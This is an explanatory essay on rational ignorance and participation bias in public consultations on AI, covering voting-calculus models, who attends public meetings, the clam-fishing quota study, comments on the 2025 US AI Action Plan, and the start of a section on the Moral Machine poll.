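# Rational ignorance and participation bias in public input on AI

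## Why few people take part, and why they differ from the rest

Rational ignorance is the choice not to learn about a question because doing so would take more time and effort than the knowledge is likely to be worth. Economists developed the idea to explain why voters know so little about politics. Participation bias is the gap between the views of those who take part in a vote, survey or consultation and the views of the target population, meaning everyone the organisers want to represent. Both arise because taking part and thinking hard take time, and one person's answer rarely changes the result.

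AI companies and governments now face both problems because they have begun asking the public how AI systems should behave. Governments hold hearings and invite written comments. The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI have paid members of the public to propose or judge rules for chatbots, and Snohomish County, in Washington State, has used a lottery to invite residents to an assembly on AI. Companies also employ raters to compare model answers, and may use their judgements in training. In each case a small group stands in for a much larger one, and how well it does so depends on who its members are and how much thought they gave the matter.

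### Two decisions: whether to take part, and whether to find out first

The standard account of why people don't take part comes from the American economist Anthony Downs. In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957), he assumed that citizens act only when the marginal return exceeds the marginal cost, and asked what such people would do about politics. His answer has two parts, which later writers often treat as one.

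In Downs's book of the same year, *An Economic Theory of Democracy*, each voter decides whether to vote by estimating the benefits that each party would bring if it governed and subtracting one from the other. If the difference is zero, the voter abstains. Real voters can only guess at these benefits, so they miss small differences between the parties. Downs expected more people to abstain for that reason, even before accounting for the time and effort of going to the polls.

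The other decision is whether to gather information before choosing. Downs argued that information is worth having if it leads a voter to pick the better party, but that the voter's choice doesn't affect who governs unless that single vote settles the election. Because voting takes little effort, a great many people vote, which makes the chance of casting the decisive vote tiny. Even a trivial effort to become informed therefore outweighs the expected benefit, however much the voter would lose under the wrong party. Downs called the resulting ignorance "a highly rational response to the facts of political life", whereas others had seen it as apathy.

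Downs described a stream of "free" information that reaches everyone through talk at work, the radio in the car or a newspaper at the barber's. The rational ignorance argument applies only to information people would have to seek out. Even there, Downs allowed exceptions for people who enjoy being informed, expect a very close result, want to sway other people's votes, or lobby the government directly.

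Most people would still benefit from a well-informed electorate, so the outcome is a collective failure. Everybody in the majority gains from better policy whether or not they did any reading, so each person does best by leaving the reading to others. The state gets round this kind of problem in national defence by taxing everyone. Downs saw no equivalent for knowledge, since people can't measure how well informed a citizen is or agree on how informed one should be.

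Downs also argued that when most people are silent and uninformed, officials have to learn what the public wants from intermediaries, some of whom pose as the public's representatives while pursuing their own ends. A rational government discounts their claims but cannot ignore them, so influence is unequal even though votes are equal. This reasoning applies directly to consultations.

### The calculus of voting

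In 1968 the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook put the first of these decisions into a formula that researchers still use. A person takes part if

pB − C + D > 0.

Here p is the pivotal probability, the chance that one person's input changes the collective result. B is the benefit to that person of getting their preferred result instead of the other one. C is the participation cost in time, effort and money. D is whatever the person gets from taking part regardless of the result, such as the sense of having done a duty. *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) compares voting without D to buying a lottery ticket, which is not a good buy just because the prize is large.

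Unlike an election result, the result of a consultation usually doesn't bind the people who hold it. A company that surveys the public about its chatbot may follow all, part or none of the answer. The formula therefore needs another factor, q, the chance that the sponsor acts on the input at all, and the condition becomes qpB − C + D > 0. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2012) made a similar two-step calculation for American presidential elections in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, multiplying the chance that a voter's state is necessary for victory by the chance that the state's vote is tied if the state is necessary.

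Some invented numbers show how the parts interact. Suppose a rule for AI systems is worth $1,000 to someone, the sponsor has a one in ten chance of following the majority, and 1,000 other people are answering. If the public is evenly split, p is about 2.5%, as the next section works out, and the person's answer is worth $2.50 to them. That is little reason to fill in a twenty-minute form. With 40 others answering, the same answer is worth about $12.50, and with a million, eight cents.

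Now take somebody who is unsure which side is better and would choose correctly 60% of the time. Three hours of reading would raise that to 80%. The reading improves the decision by a fifth of the full stake, so in the group of 1,000 it is worth 50 cents, for three hours' work. This is why the two decisions come apart. A sense of duty, or a fee, can easily cover the cost of answering and leave the cost of learning uncovered. (What payment does for attention in practice is an empirical matter, which OpenAI's survey helps to settle.)

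### How often one answer decides

The 2.5% comes from a simple model in which an even number n of other people each vote yes or no as if tossing a fair coin. One more vote decides the matter when the others tie. They can split evenly in n!/((n/2)!)² ways, each with probability (1/2)ⁿ. The product of these is the probability of a tie, and it is roughly √(2/(πn)) by Stirling's approximation for large factorials, which *Asymptotic Analysis of Voting* (2012) applies to this same problem. If a coin toss would otherwise have settled the tie, the extra vote changes the result only half the time, but this factor of two doesn't affect the argument below.

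A tie is most likely when the public is evenly split. If a share s of the public favours one side, the chance of a tie under an even split is multiplied by (4s(1 − s)) raised to the power n/2. For a split of 52 to 48, 4s(1 − s) is 0.9984, so the multiplier is about 0.97 when n is 40 and effectively zero when n is one million.

| Other people voting | Chance of a tie, 50–50 public | Chance of a tie, 52–48 public |
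|---|---|---|
| 40 | 13% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08% | less than 1 in 10³⁵⁰ |

Members of a small group have influence even when opinion leans one way, which is part of why people in a citizens' assembly of a few dozen have more reason to study the question.

The bottom right-hand figure is questionable, though, because it depends on knowing the 52–48 split for certain, and nobody knows public opinion that precisely before the count. If all we know is that support is between 45% and 55%, with every value equally likely, then among a million voters that range contains about 100,000 possible vote totals, one of which is a tie. The chance of a tie is then about 1 in 100,000, which is small but far higher than 1 in 10³⁵⁰.

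The philosopher Toby Ord generalises the point in *Casting the decisive vote*. His proof, as summarised in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), assumes only that the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak, and takes two inputs, the number of voters (n) and the underdog's chance of winning. Unless the underdog has almost no chance, the probability that one vote decides the result cannot fall much below 1/n. This is because, with the peak on the favourite's side, an exact tie is at least as likely as any particular total that gives the underdog victory. The underdog's overall chance is spread across those totals, and a tie must be at least as likely as their average.

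Data from real elections support a chance of casting the decisive vote close to 1/n. In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi tested the coin-tossing model on American and European elections and rejected it because it predicts far too many close results in large electorates. For the 2008 presidential election, Gelman, Silver and Edlin put the chance of a decisive vote at about 1 in 10 million in the four states where a vote mattered most, which included New Mexico and Virginia. The table's middle column therefore overstates the chance for large groups, and its right-hand column understates it. For an online poll with a million participants, around one in a million is a sensible first guess, and the chance is higher the more evenly opinion is split.

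Many consultations report a percentage instead of taking a majority decision, so each extra answer shifts the result slightly, but this gives people less reason to take part than it might seem. If the sponsor acts only once support passes some level, one person's answer matters only if it brings support exactly to that level, and the arithmetic is the same as for a tied vote. If the sponsor responds gradually, the tiny shift has to be worth more than the time spent answering. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, political scientists now firmly reject the similar idea that a bigger margin gives an election winner a stronger mandate.

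### If nobody votes, one vote decides

The argument undermines itself if everyone follows it. If everyone decides that voting is pointless and stays at home, a single voter can choose the government, and voting becomes extremely worthwhile. If everyone then votes, it becomes pointless again. Large numbers of people do vote, which comparing pB with C alone cannot explain, and this problem is known as the turnout paradox.

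Game theorists answer by letting p depend on how many others take part, and looking for a level of turnout at which nobody wants to change their mind. Osborne, in *Voting with two alternatives*, gives a model in which each person knows only their own cost of voting. In equilibrium, people vote if their cost is below some threshold. That removes the contradiction, but in a large population the model has few people voting, which is still a poor description of national elections. It is a much better description of consultations. (Osborne adds that high turnout is possible if people try to avoid their worst regret instead of maximising their expected gain.)

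Gersbach, Schichl and Tejada (2025), in *No Midcost Democracy*, extended this approach to examine how the cost of voting affects the result. In their model, a majority prefers option A to option B. Some citizens, called partisans, always vote, while the rest vote only when their chance of changing the result justifies the cost. When the cost is negligible, A wins because nearly everyone on at least one side turns out. A also wins when the cost is high, because only partisans vote and they lean towards A just as the public does. At intermediate costs, there are equilibria in which each option has an even chance of winning. Supporters of A have more allies to rely on, so they turn out at a lower rate, and the two sides end up with the same expected number of votes. For example, if the public were split 60 to 40 and there were no partisans, turnout of 2% on the larger side and 3% on the smaller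 would produce this tie.

So a modest inconvenience can erase a clear majority even when everyone faces the same inconvenience and has the same stakes. The reassuring result for cases where taking part is very inconvenient is more fragile, because it depends on the assumption that partisans hold the same mix of opinions as everyone else. People who would answer any consultation on AI, however inconvenient, probably include many campaigners and industry staff, and there is little reason to expect their opinions to divide as the public's do. Research on public meetings casts further doubt on the assumption, since the people who attend often hold more extreme views.

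The other answers rely on D. Most citizens in surveys believe they have a duty to vote, which gives them a reason to do so however small their chance of changing the result. Others vote to express themselves, much as a football fan shouts at a television without expecting to affect the score. Osborne (2025), in *Ethical voting and expressive voting*, shows that when people vote for reasons like these, turnout need not fall as the electorate grows.

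Critics complain that D explains too much, because whenever people vote when it seems against their interest to do so, a theorist can credit them with a large enough sense of duty. *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting* (2006), a retrospective note on Riker and Ordeshook's article, acknowledges that the charge of tautology arose, but says the original aim was to show that people respond to how competitive an election is. The formula holds up better for this more modest purpose. It may not predict the level of turnout, but it does suggest which way turnout will move when p, B or C changes. For instance, *Are They Willing to Participate?* (Raeisi Sarkandiz, 2025) reviews research which found that Switzerland's introduction of postal voting raised participation by about four percent.

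B can also be larger for a person who cares about everybody affected, not only about their own gain. This benefit rises with the size of the population while the probability of being pivotal falls, so the two roughly cancel. Ord makes this point in favour of voting, but the Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out that a vote that can do a great deal of good can do as much harm if the voter has misjudged the question.

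Duty probably motivates people less in a consultation on AI than in an election, because few people grow up believing that a good citizen should fill in a company's web form. The wish to express a view is just as strong as in an election, and it is strongest in people who already have one. People can satisfy that wish even if their view is wrong, and because their answer will almost certainly change nothing, a mistake is unlikely to harm them.

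### What the simple model leaves out

In *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, the philosopher Thomas Christiano (2019) thinks that much of the pessimism about voters is based on a caricature of Downs. He calls it the crude Downsian model and traces it to three assumptions: that people care little about the common good, that they act as isolated maximisers rather than as members of groups doing their fair share, and that they can act well only on reasons they understand for themselves. On Christiano's reading, Downs held none of these assumptions and plainly rejected the last.

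Christiano's most damaging objection is that surveys find educated and affluent people better informed about politics than others. If ignorance were simply the rational response to having a negligible vote, they should be as ignorant as anybody, or more so, since they are better placed to see the logic. Christiano explains the difference with Downs's own notion of free information. A lawyer learns about legislation, and a manager about taxes and regulation, because the job requires it. They can then use that knowledge in politics without extra effort, and they learn more from colleagues and friends with similar jobs. A dishwasher learns much less about politics through work. Christiano cites research suggesting that union members are better informed than other workers on matters that affect them, which fits the same explanation.

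The effort needed to give an informed answer in a consultation on AI varies widely between people, and it is lowest for those who build the systems, sell them or use them all day at work. They can use what they already know to answer a question about how a chatbot should handle medical advice, while a person who has hardly used a chatbot would have to start from nothing.

Christiano also points out that people manage well in most of life by relying on what others know. Surveys find that between 30% and 60% of people get basic political questions wrong, but people do no better on questions about the food they eat or the machines they depend on, and they get by because they trust doctors, mechanics and friends. In politics, they can rely on parties and unions in the same way. Christiano adds that democracies have served newly enfranchised groups rather well, which would be odd if those groups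 voted in ignorance. This is a persuasive defence of elections, but it applies less well to a survey on the behaviour of AI systems, where a respondent usually has no party label to go by and has not seen many of the questions before.

A different criticism is that people make no such calculation. Jeffrey Friedman and others argue that most citizens have never considered the odds of casting a decisive vote, and that most people who decline to register do not give those odds as their reason. On this view political ignorance is radical, meaning that people do not know what they are missing and so never chose to remain ignorant of it. Gibbons, in *Political Ignorance is Both Rational and Radical*, argues that both accounts are true of different people and different facts. Someone who overhears colleagues discussing a candidate's economic plan and lets the matter drop has chosen not to learn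 about it. But almost nobody has chosen to ignore the scholarly literature on John Locke's theory of property, because so few people know it exists. Gibbons adds that people can respond to incentives without noticing, in which case their ignorance can be both rational and radical.

Making it easier to take part, or paying people to do so, can change the mind of someone who saw an invitation and ignored it. Neither helps with someone who never heard of the consultation, but posting them an invitation can. Gibbons doubts that incentives fail only where ignorance is radical, and thinks the complexity of the information matters more. People will look up a simple fact if they have a reason to, but weighing a chatbot's helpfulness against its risks is more complex than that.

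### When low turnout distorts the result

Low turnout becomes a problem when the people who take part hold different opinions from those who do not. If a random 1% of the public responds, the result will still be accurate to within ordinary sampling error.

The size of the problem has an exact expression. Give each person i a probability rᵢ of taking part, and let yᵢ be 1 if that person supports a proposal and 0 if not. In a large population, support among participants comes to the average of rᵢyᵢ divided by the average of rᵢ. Subtracting true support, which is the average of yᵢ, leaves

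bias = Cov(r, y) / r̄,

the covariance between the probability of taking part and the opinion, divided by the average probability of taking part. If willingness to respond is unrelated to opinion, the covariance is zero and so is the bias, at any level of turnout.

Respondents' views can differ greatly from the public's. Suppose 10% of people care strongly about a proposed rule for AI systems, and 80% of them back it. Among the other 90% of people, only 40% back it. True support is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 40% = 44%. If 20% of the first group and 1% of the second respond to the consultation, every 1,000 people produce 20 responses from the first group and 9 from the second. About 19.6 of those 29 respondents back the rule, which is 68%. The consultation shows majority support for a rule that most people don't back, even though no one was dishonest.

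The formula does not include the number of responses. In a country of a million people, this consultation would collect 29,000 answers, with a conventional margin of error of about half a percentage point, yet its result would be wrong by 24 points. A random sample of 100 people, with a margin of error of roughly 10 points, would usually come closer. Publicity that doubled every response rate, to 40% and 2%, would leave measured support at 68%, because the result depends on the ratio between the two groups' response rates. If an easier form and a small payment to respondents raised the rates to 30% for the strongly concerned and 10% for everyone else, measured support would fall to 50%, six points from the truth.

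The calculus of voting explains why such ratios arise. People who care strongly have a larger B and more to express, so they respond at higher rates wherever taking part is voluntary. This distorts the result if strong feeling goes with a particular opinion. The two often go together, because a rule tends to matter most to the people it would protect and the people it would restrict, and these groups are seldom the same size or equally easy to mobilise.

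Even if strong feelings ought to count for more, that would not mean 68% of the public supports the rule. Downs thought that a government seeking votes would have to give strong feelings extra weight, since people with an intense interest in one policy may vote on that policy alone. That is a fair argument about what a politician should do with the 68%. A sponsor that wants to take intensity into account can ask people how much they care.

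### Where people drop out

The probability of taking part is the product of six probabilities, one for each point at which people can drop out between the target population and the final result. First, the organisers have to reach them. They have to be eligible, which may depend on age, residence, language or having an account with the company. They have to be willing, and self-selection (people deciding for themselves whether to take part) has most of its effect at this step. They have to be present on the day, or finish the form they started. They have to be attentive enough for their answer to reflect a view. Finally, the sponsor has to count what they said, after any filtering and merging.

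Different parts of the theory apply at different stages. Radical ignorance matters mostly at the first, because people the organisers never reach have nothing to weigh up. The balance of pB, C and D determines whether people are willing to take part, and it matters again if they find they need a babysitter to attend an evening meeting. Rational ignorance in Downs's sense appears as inattention. People who click at random stay in the sample and pull the result of a yes-or-no question towards 50%. If a fifth of the respondents in the example had done so, the result would have been 64% instead of 68%, which is slightly nearer the truth even though the sample would be no more representative.

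Modest differences at each of the six points multiply. If one group is 1.3 times as likely as another to get through each point, it ends up almost five times as heavily represented. An organiser who examined any one point might find nothing alarming, and correcting only one, say by translating the invitation or paying for childcare, would still leave that group nearly four times as heavily represented as the other.

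## Public hearings and open comment periods

A public hearing or an open comment period lets anyone interested in a decision speak or write to the officials who will make it. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires federal agencies to invite comments before issuing most new rules. Agencies also ask for comments on plans and strategies that have no legal force. Participants select themselves, so the result depends heavily on who thinks taking part is worth the trouble.

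The calculus of voting describes a choice between fixed options, but a person at a meeting can argue for any policy and pull the final compromise towards it. *Meetings with costly participation* (Osborne, Rosenthal and Turner, 2000) models who attends such meetings.

### A model of who attends

In their model, a group must choose a policy, which in the simplest case is a number, such as a tax rate or a fishing limit. Each person has a favourite policy and is worse off the further the outcome is from it. Everyone decides separately whether to attend a meeting, and attending costs c. The outcome is a compromise among the attendees' favourite policies, such as their average or their median (the middle value, or the midpoint of the two middle values when the number of attendees is even). If only one person attends, their favourite becomes the policy, and if nobody attends, a default applies.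 In equilibrium, nobody wants to change their decision about attending, given who else attends.

The average is the easier rule to work through. Suppose that each person's loss is simply the distance between the outcome and their favourite policy, and that k people attend. If someone at distance d from the average stays at home, the average of the other k − 1 people moves a further d/(k − 1) away from that person's favourite. Attending is worthwhile only if this shift is at least as large as the cost, so every attendee must have

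d ≥ c(k − 1).

Suppose k people attend and the policy is the average of their favourite policies. A newcomer whose favourite is at distance d from that average would pull it closer by d/(k + 1), so if attending carries a burden c, everyone who stays away must have d ≤ c(k + 1). The people who attend are therefore those far from the outcome. Osborne and colleagues prove this more generally, assuming that each further step away from a person's favourite policy hurts at least as much as the last and that the direction of the step makes no difference. If the policy is a single number, they show without either assumption that, on at least one side of the outcome, nobody close to it attends.

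The same inequality limits how many people attend. Suppose favourite policies range from −1 to 1 and the cost of attending is 0.1. With k attendees, each one's favourite policy must be at least 0.1 × (k − 1) from the average. There are attendees on both sides of the average, and on at least one side nobody can be more than 1 away, so 0.1 × (k − 1) cannot exceed 1. At most eleven people attend, whether the population is a thousand or a million, so the share that attends shrinks towards zero as the population grows.

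The median gives different results, and it matters because it is the natural outcome of majority voting. With an odd number of attendees, no other policy can beat it in a head-to-head vote. Osborne (2000), in *Understanding Participatory Democracy*, gives the example of a school meeting about homework. Five parents want no homework and five want three hours a day, so the median is an hour and a half. If one more parent who wants no homework attends, the median falls to zero. If views were more spread out, with the middle parent wanting 30 minutes and the next one down wanting 25, the same newcomer would lower the median only to 27.5 minutes and would have little reason to give up an evening to attend.

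Parents with moderate views can also shift the outcome of the divided meeting, but they gain less by doing so. A parent who wants an hour of homework would become the middle attendee and get exactly that, which is half an hour closer to their preference than the outcome without them. If one of the ten parents already there left, the other camp would have a majority, and the outcome would move an hour and a half further from what the departing parent wants. If parents dislike an evening out as much as being 45 minutes from their preferred policy, the ten keep coming and the moderate stays at home.

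Nothing so far limits the size of the two camps. With 500 parents on each side, one more would still move the median from an hour and a half to zero. When the outcome is the median, the result about low attendance therefore needs another condition. Osborne and colleagues add a small chance that something, such as a flat tyre, keeps away a person who meant to attend. If that chance is 10% and each camp has five parents, a parent who gets to the meeting has a 72% chance of changing the result. With 500 in each camp, the chance falls to about 8%, because the two camps rarely lose exactly the same number of people. Large meetings are therefore no longer worth attending. The proof assumes that favourite policies spread evenly enough around the centre to leave no large gaps as the population grows, and that the burden of attending is smaller than an extremist's loss under a central policy.

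Flat tyres also make the outcome erratic. With five parents in each camp, both sides arrive in equal numbers only 46% of the time. Otherwise the larger side decides, and the school either abolishes homework or sets three hours of it. Osborne and colleagues prove that the chance of such an extreme outcome doesn't disappear in larger populations. An average of the same views would be much steadier. If one of the parents who wanted no homework didn't arrive, the average would rise only from 1.5 hours to 1.67.

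*Meetings with Costly Participation* wrongly claimed that, under the median rule, a stable meeting always has an even number of attendees. The economists Francesco De Sinopoli and Giovanna Iannantuoni found a counterexample, and Osborne, Rosenthal and Turner (2004) worked out the equilibria they had missed in a reply of the same title. With an odd number, one attendee's favourite policy is the outcome itself, and that person comes because the median would otherwise move to the midpoint between the two neighbouring attendees' favourites. Osborne and colleagues conceded that this case fits poorly with their description of all attendees as extremists. A range of moderate views is still absent from the meeting, but it lies to one side of the outcome instead of surrounding it. The original claim is correct if favourite policies are evenly spaced.

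### A test on clam fishing

Osborne and colleagues supported their model with stories about American hearings. In Rhode Island, sport fishers who wanted conservation and commercial fishers who wanted larger catches dominated two successive hearings, and the policy favoured first one group and then the other. Stories like this can't show that moderates stay away, because they leave out everyone who didn't attend. Turner and Weninger (2004) avoided this problem in an empirical study whose main title is also *Meetings with costly participation*. They studied an industry in which they could identify every firm that a decision affected.

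The industry fishes for surf clams and ocean quahogs, another kind of clam, off the coast between New Jersey and Virginia. A regional council sets an annual catch limit for each. Firms own tradable shares of the limit, known as quota, which they can use or rent out. Turner and Weninger went through the minutes of 19 meetings between 1990 and 1998 at which officials discussed the limits, and matched the people present to a list of 87 firms.

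Quota gives these firms opposed interests. A firm that owns quota but no boats lives off the rent, and a lower limit makes quota scarcer and more valuable. A firm that has boats but must rent quota wants a higher limit. Turner and Weninger placed each firm on a scale from −1 to 1 with the formula

position = (clams handled − quota owned) / (clams handled + quota owned),

where "clams handled" is whichever is larger of the bushels the firm caught and the bushels it processed. A firm that handles 90,000 bushels and owns quota for 30,000 scores 0.5. To check the scale, they compared it with what firms had asked for at meetings. Firms that argued for a higher quahog limit averaged 0.29, and those that argued for a lower one averaged −0.40. For surf clams, the expected pattern appeared only after they removed one unusual firm.

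Only 27 of the 87 firms ever attended, and no meeting drew more than 17. The firms that came owned 2.1 boats on average and had offices about 140 miles from the meeting, while the others owned 0.2 boats and were about 230 miles away. Allowing for a firm's size, its distance and the year, Turner and Weninger estimated that firms towards either end of the scale were more likely to attend than those in the middle, but only when the catch limit was binding, meaning that the industry was catching all it was allowed to. A move of one standard deviation towards the boat-owning end raised an average firm's chance of attending a given meeting from 1.2% to 2.3%, and a similar move towards the quota-owning end raised it to 1.7%.

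The study's most persuasive evidence is the difference between years when the catch limit was binding and years when it was not. When the industry leaves part of the limit uncaught, a slightly higher or lower limit matters little to anyone, so extreme firms lose their special reason to attend. If they simply liked meetings more than other firms did, they would have kept coming in those years.

Firms that owned only quota rarely attended, despite being at the very end of the scale. Turner and Weninger count 49 such firms, of which only seven ever came to a meeting. Most were small, so they had little at stake, and they probably found meetings unpleasant because fishermen disliked absentee owners. The basic model assumes that attending is equally burdensome for everyone and that everyone is equally sensitive to the outcome. If burden or sensitivity varies, someone with extreme preferences may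 still stay home. Turner and Weninger allowed for this by treating the quota-only firms as a separate category, so their finding about extreme positions mostly concerns the other firms.

The study provides less evidence on whether attendance changes decisions. Council members reported that it did. For example, staff recommended raising the surf clam limit by 5% for 2002, and the council raised it by 10%, mainly at the industry's request. But Turner and Weninger's statistical test for a link between who attended and how the limits changed was inconclusive.

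Turner and Weninger doubted that slightly lowering the cost of attending meetings would bring in moderates, and the inequality for the average supports them. If a thousand people hold views spread evenly from −1 to 1, a cost of 0.1 brings about ten of them to the meeting, all at least 0.9 from the outcome. Halving the cost brings about twenty, all at least 0.95 from the outcome, so the meeting is larger but no more moderate. But a payment that covers the whole cost gives even people with mild preferences a reason to come. Athens tried something similar in the fourth century BC, when it began paying citizens about a day's wage to attend its assembly. For contentious decisions, Turner and Weninger suggested requiring a few randomly chosen firms to attend, which is selection by lottery on a small scale.

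### The AI Action Plan

In January 2025, President Trump ordered his administration to produce an AI Action Plan, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what should go into it. Anyone could respond, though the invitation mentioned universities, industry and state, local and tribal governments. The comment period closed on 15 March, and NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses, about one for every 34,000 US residents. The White House's *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House’s AI Action Plan* (2025) presents the number as a sign of Americans' deep interest in AI.

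That is still a large number for a consultation on AI. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three earlier consultations: an American call for comments on AI models whose weights anyone can download, an Australian discussion paper on responsible AI, and a Colombian plan for adopting AI ethically. They found that none of the three governments had advertised its consultation widely.

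| Consultation | Responses | From individuals |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | 10,068 | 93% |
| US downloadable models, 2024 | 326 | 74% |
| Australia, 2023 | 510 | 36% of the 447 published |
| Colombia | 73 | 1% |

(The Colombian form asked people about their field of work, so academics and company employees who may have been writing for themselves appear under other headings.)

The 93% figure for the Action Plan comes from *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) by IFP, a Washington think tank that used AI to sort the responses. IFP counted 9,313 responses from individuals, about 40% of them anonymous or under an obvious pseudonym. About 95% of the individuals wrote about AI and copyright, and many described the effects on artists. IFP judged more than 90% of the individual responses to be extremely short, negative and without substance.

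Organisations wrote about other subjects. IFP selected 721 responses from companies, universities, associations and campaign groups, and extracted 4,784 recommendations. Of these, 1,129 concerned infrastructure, including power stations and data centres, and 605 concerned evidence about the risks of AI. Developers of the most advanced AI systems concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and avoided ethics, civil rights and evidence of risk.

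The large response seems to have come more from concern about copyright than from interest in AI policy in general. Weeks later, the same White House office asked for comments on a plan for AI research, and NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* lists only 333 replies. Artists who believed that AI companies had used their work without permission had far more at stake in the Action Plan than most people, and they already had a clear view.

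Commenters may also have had help with the writing. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal consultations on AI, and they reproduce two almost identical letters, one from an artist in the animation industry and the other from the owner of a small business with clients in entertainment. Both letters object to OpenAI and Google asking for special exceptions to copyright law.

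The number of Action Plan comments that followed a template is uncertain. Tran and colleagues set aside 10,452 comments shorter than two pages and describe 2,024 of them as form comments. That count can't serve as an estimate for the Action Plan because it covers all 40 consultations. It may also include original remarks that people typed into a web form, and it leaves out any copied letters among the 8,327 short comments that they attribute to individuals.

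The White House published the plan in July 2025. IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis from an association of privacy professionals, compares it with the 755 responses that did not come from individuals. The plan includes several of the organisations' common requests, among them AI education, retraining for workers, a stronger electricity grid and closer cooperation between government and industry, but it omits others, including a federal privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. It also omits copyright, which was the subject of some 8,800 comments, nearly nine in ten of the total, if IFP's percentages are right.

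*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) used statistical software to compare the topics in the comments with those in the plan, and reached a similar conclusion. The plan mostly reflects the private sector's concerns, and individuals' worries about how AI affects their lives appear less. Neither comparison proves that company comments shaped the plan. The administration had commissioned the plan in an order about "removing barriers" to American leadership in AI, so it probably agreed with much of the industry before reading any comments. It also prioritised its own campaign against "woke AI", which few organisations had mentioned.

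### Where the model fits

The Action Plan comments resemble the model in that very few people took part, and most of those who did seem to have had strong feelings. The comments can't show that moderates stayed away, because they contain no information about the views of people who didn't submit one.

The rest of the model fits less well. It treats the outcome as a compromise among the participants, but a compromise would not have left out copyright, the subject of nearly nine in ten comments. The government was free to discount the comments, and it did. In the calculus of voting, q is the chance that the sponsor acts on the input, and it was very low for a letter about copyright. The model's prediction of wild swings is also less convincing here, because it depends on a median along a single scale. IFP sorted the organisations' recommendations into 20 topics, and no official was taking a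 median.

The model also does not explain why more than 9,000 individuals wrote, most of them on the same subject, when any one of them could have stayed silent without affecting the plan. One explanation is that they wanted to express a view. Another is that writing takes little effort, because a person can adapt a template letter in a few minutes.

Organised groups share the work and expense of taking part, whereas in the model every attendee bears the full burden and counts as one voice. A campaign can write one letter for thousands of people to send, and a trade association can prepare one long response on behalf of hundreds of firms, each paying a small part of the bill. A tally of comments counts the campaign as thousands and the association as one, though the association may have more influence. Tran and colleagues excluded mass campaigns from their analysis partly because earlier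 research had found that they have little measurable effect on final rules.

Officials do respond to some comments. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) used language models to compare 42.3 million comments that 44 federal agencies received between 2016 and 2026 with the agencies' replies and final rules. They linked about 18% of the comments to a reply. Agencies agreed with 25% of these comments, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. Among comments matched to provisions that an agency had rewritten, 11% had supplied wording for the new text, compared with 26% among those matched to entirely new provisions.

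These percentages overstate an ordinary comment's chance of influencing a rule, since they cover only comments that matched a change in the rule. Similar wording also doesn't prove that a comment caused the change. Agencies must legally consider comments on a proposed rule, and courts expect them to answer the significant ones. The Action Plan was advisory, so there was less reason to explain what it left out.

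Still, the findings suggest that a comment has its best chance of influence when it gives officials wording or evidence they can use, and that kind of comment takes work. Tran and colleagues found that, at equal length, responses from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as those from businesses, while individuals cited least of all. This is what rational ignorance would lead one to expect, since an individual can object to a policy in five minutes but might need a week to document the case. (Officials who look only for citations will miss some things, though. An artist who has lost clients to AI knows something first-hand, even if the letter is four sentences long.)

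### When asking may be worse than not asking

If the people who respond are very unlike everyone else, officials might sometimes do better without their input. Nikhil Garg, who studies how cities use information from residents, considers this possibility in *Heterogeneous participation and allocation skews* (Garg, 2025). Garg conjectures that asking people what they want is worthwhile when their preferences differ by more than their rates of participation do, but the essay has no formal model and doesn't establish exact conditions.

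Garg's clearest example is New York City's street trees, which the city used to plant where residents requested them. Allowing for population, richer neighbourhoods sent in more requests, and the neighbourhoods most vulnerable to heat sent in fewer. The city has stopped taking requests and now plants on a schedule that puts the hottest areas first.

A hypothetical example illustrates the conjecture. Suppose two neighbourhoods should ideally get 60% and 40% of the new trees, and residents of the first are three times as likely to request a tree when they want one. Allocating trees by request would give the first neighbourhood 82%, so an equal split would be closer to the ideal. But if the ideal shares were 90% and 10%, requests would give the first neighbourhood 96%, and an equal split would be far worse. Participation is just as unequal in both cases, but in the second the neighbourhoods'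 needs differ so much that even distorted requests are a better guide than an equal split.

In the earlier example of a proposed AI rule, 44% of the public supported the rule, but 68% of respondents did. An official who guessed 50% without asking anyone would have been off by 6 percentage points instead of 24. If the aim is to measure public support, asking for input is worthwhile only when the officials' own guess is likely to be less accurate than the level of support among respondents.

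When participation is unequal, organisers can defend a process that still works well enough, try to make participation more equal, change the process so that the inequality does less damage, or replace it. Garg favours continuing to use what participants contribute while guaranteeing a decent result for people who stay silent. With trees, the city could decide how many each neighbourhood gets according to need, and let residents choose the exact spots. An agency consulting on AI could similarly read comments for harms and arguments it had overlooked, and survey a sample it has chosen itself to find out how many people share a view.

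## The Moral Machine: an online poll anyone could join

The Moral Machine was a website on which visitors decided whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and several other universities launched it on 23 June 2016, and their published results cover the following year and a half. It dates from before ChatGPT, when the ethics of AI often meant the ethics of self-driving cars. It attracted more than 200 times as many people as the AI Action Plan's comment period, and some of its creators later turned the answers into a working decision rule.

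### Why people played

Each visitor saw a picture of a car whose brakes had failed. In one example, staying on course would kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who were crossing against the signal, and swerving would kill the man, woman and boy in the car. The visitor clicked on the outcome they found preferable. Each session had 13 such crashes. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, explain that the software varied nine factors, such as the victims' age, sex and number, and drew 12 of the 13 crashes from about 26 million possibilities.

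At the end, players saw which character they had spared most and which they had sacrificed most. They also saw how their priorities compared with the average of all previous players, and they could share the summary with friends. The site eventually ran in ten languages. Awad and colleagues call it a "serious game" and say they made it viral on purpose, because testing nine factors at once on representative samples in hundreds of countries would have been nearly impossible.

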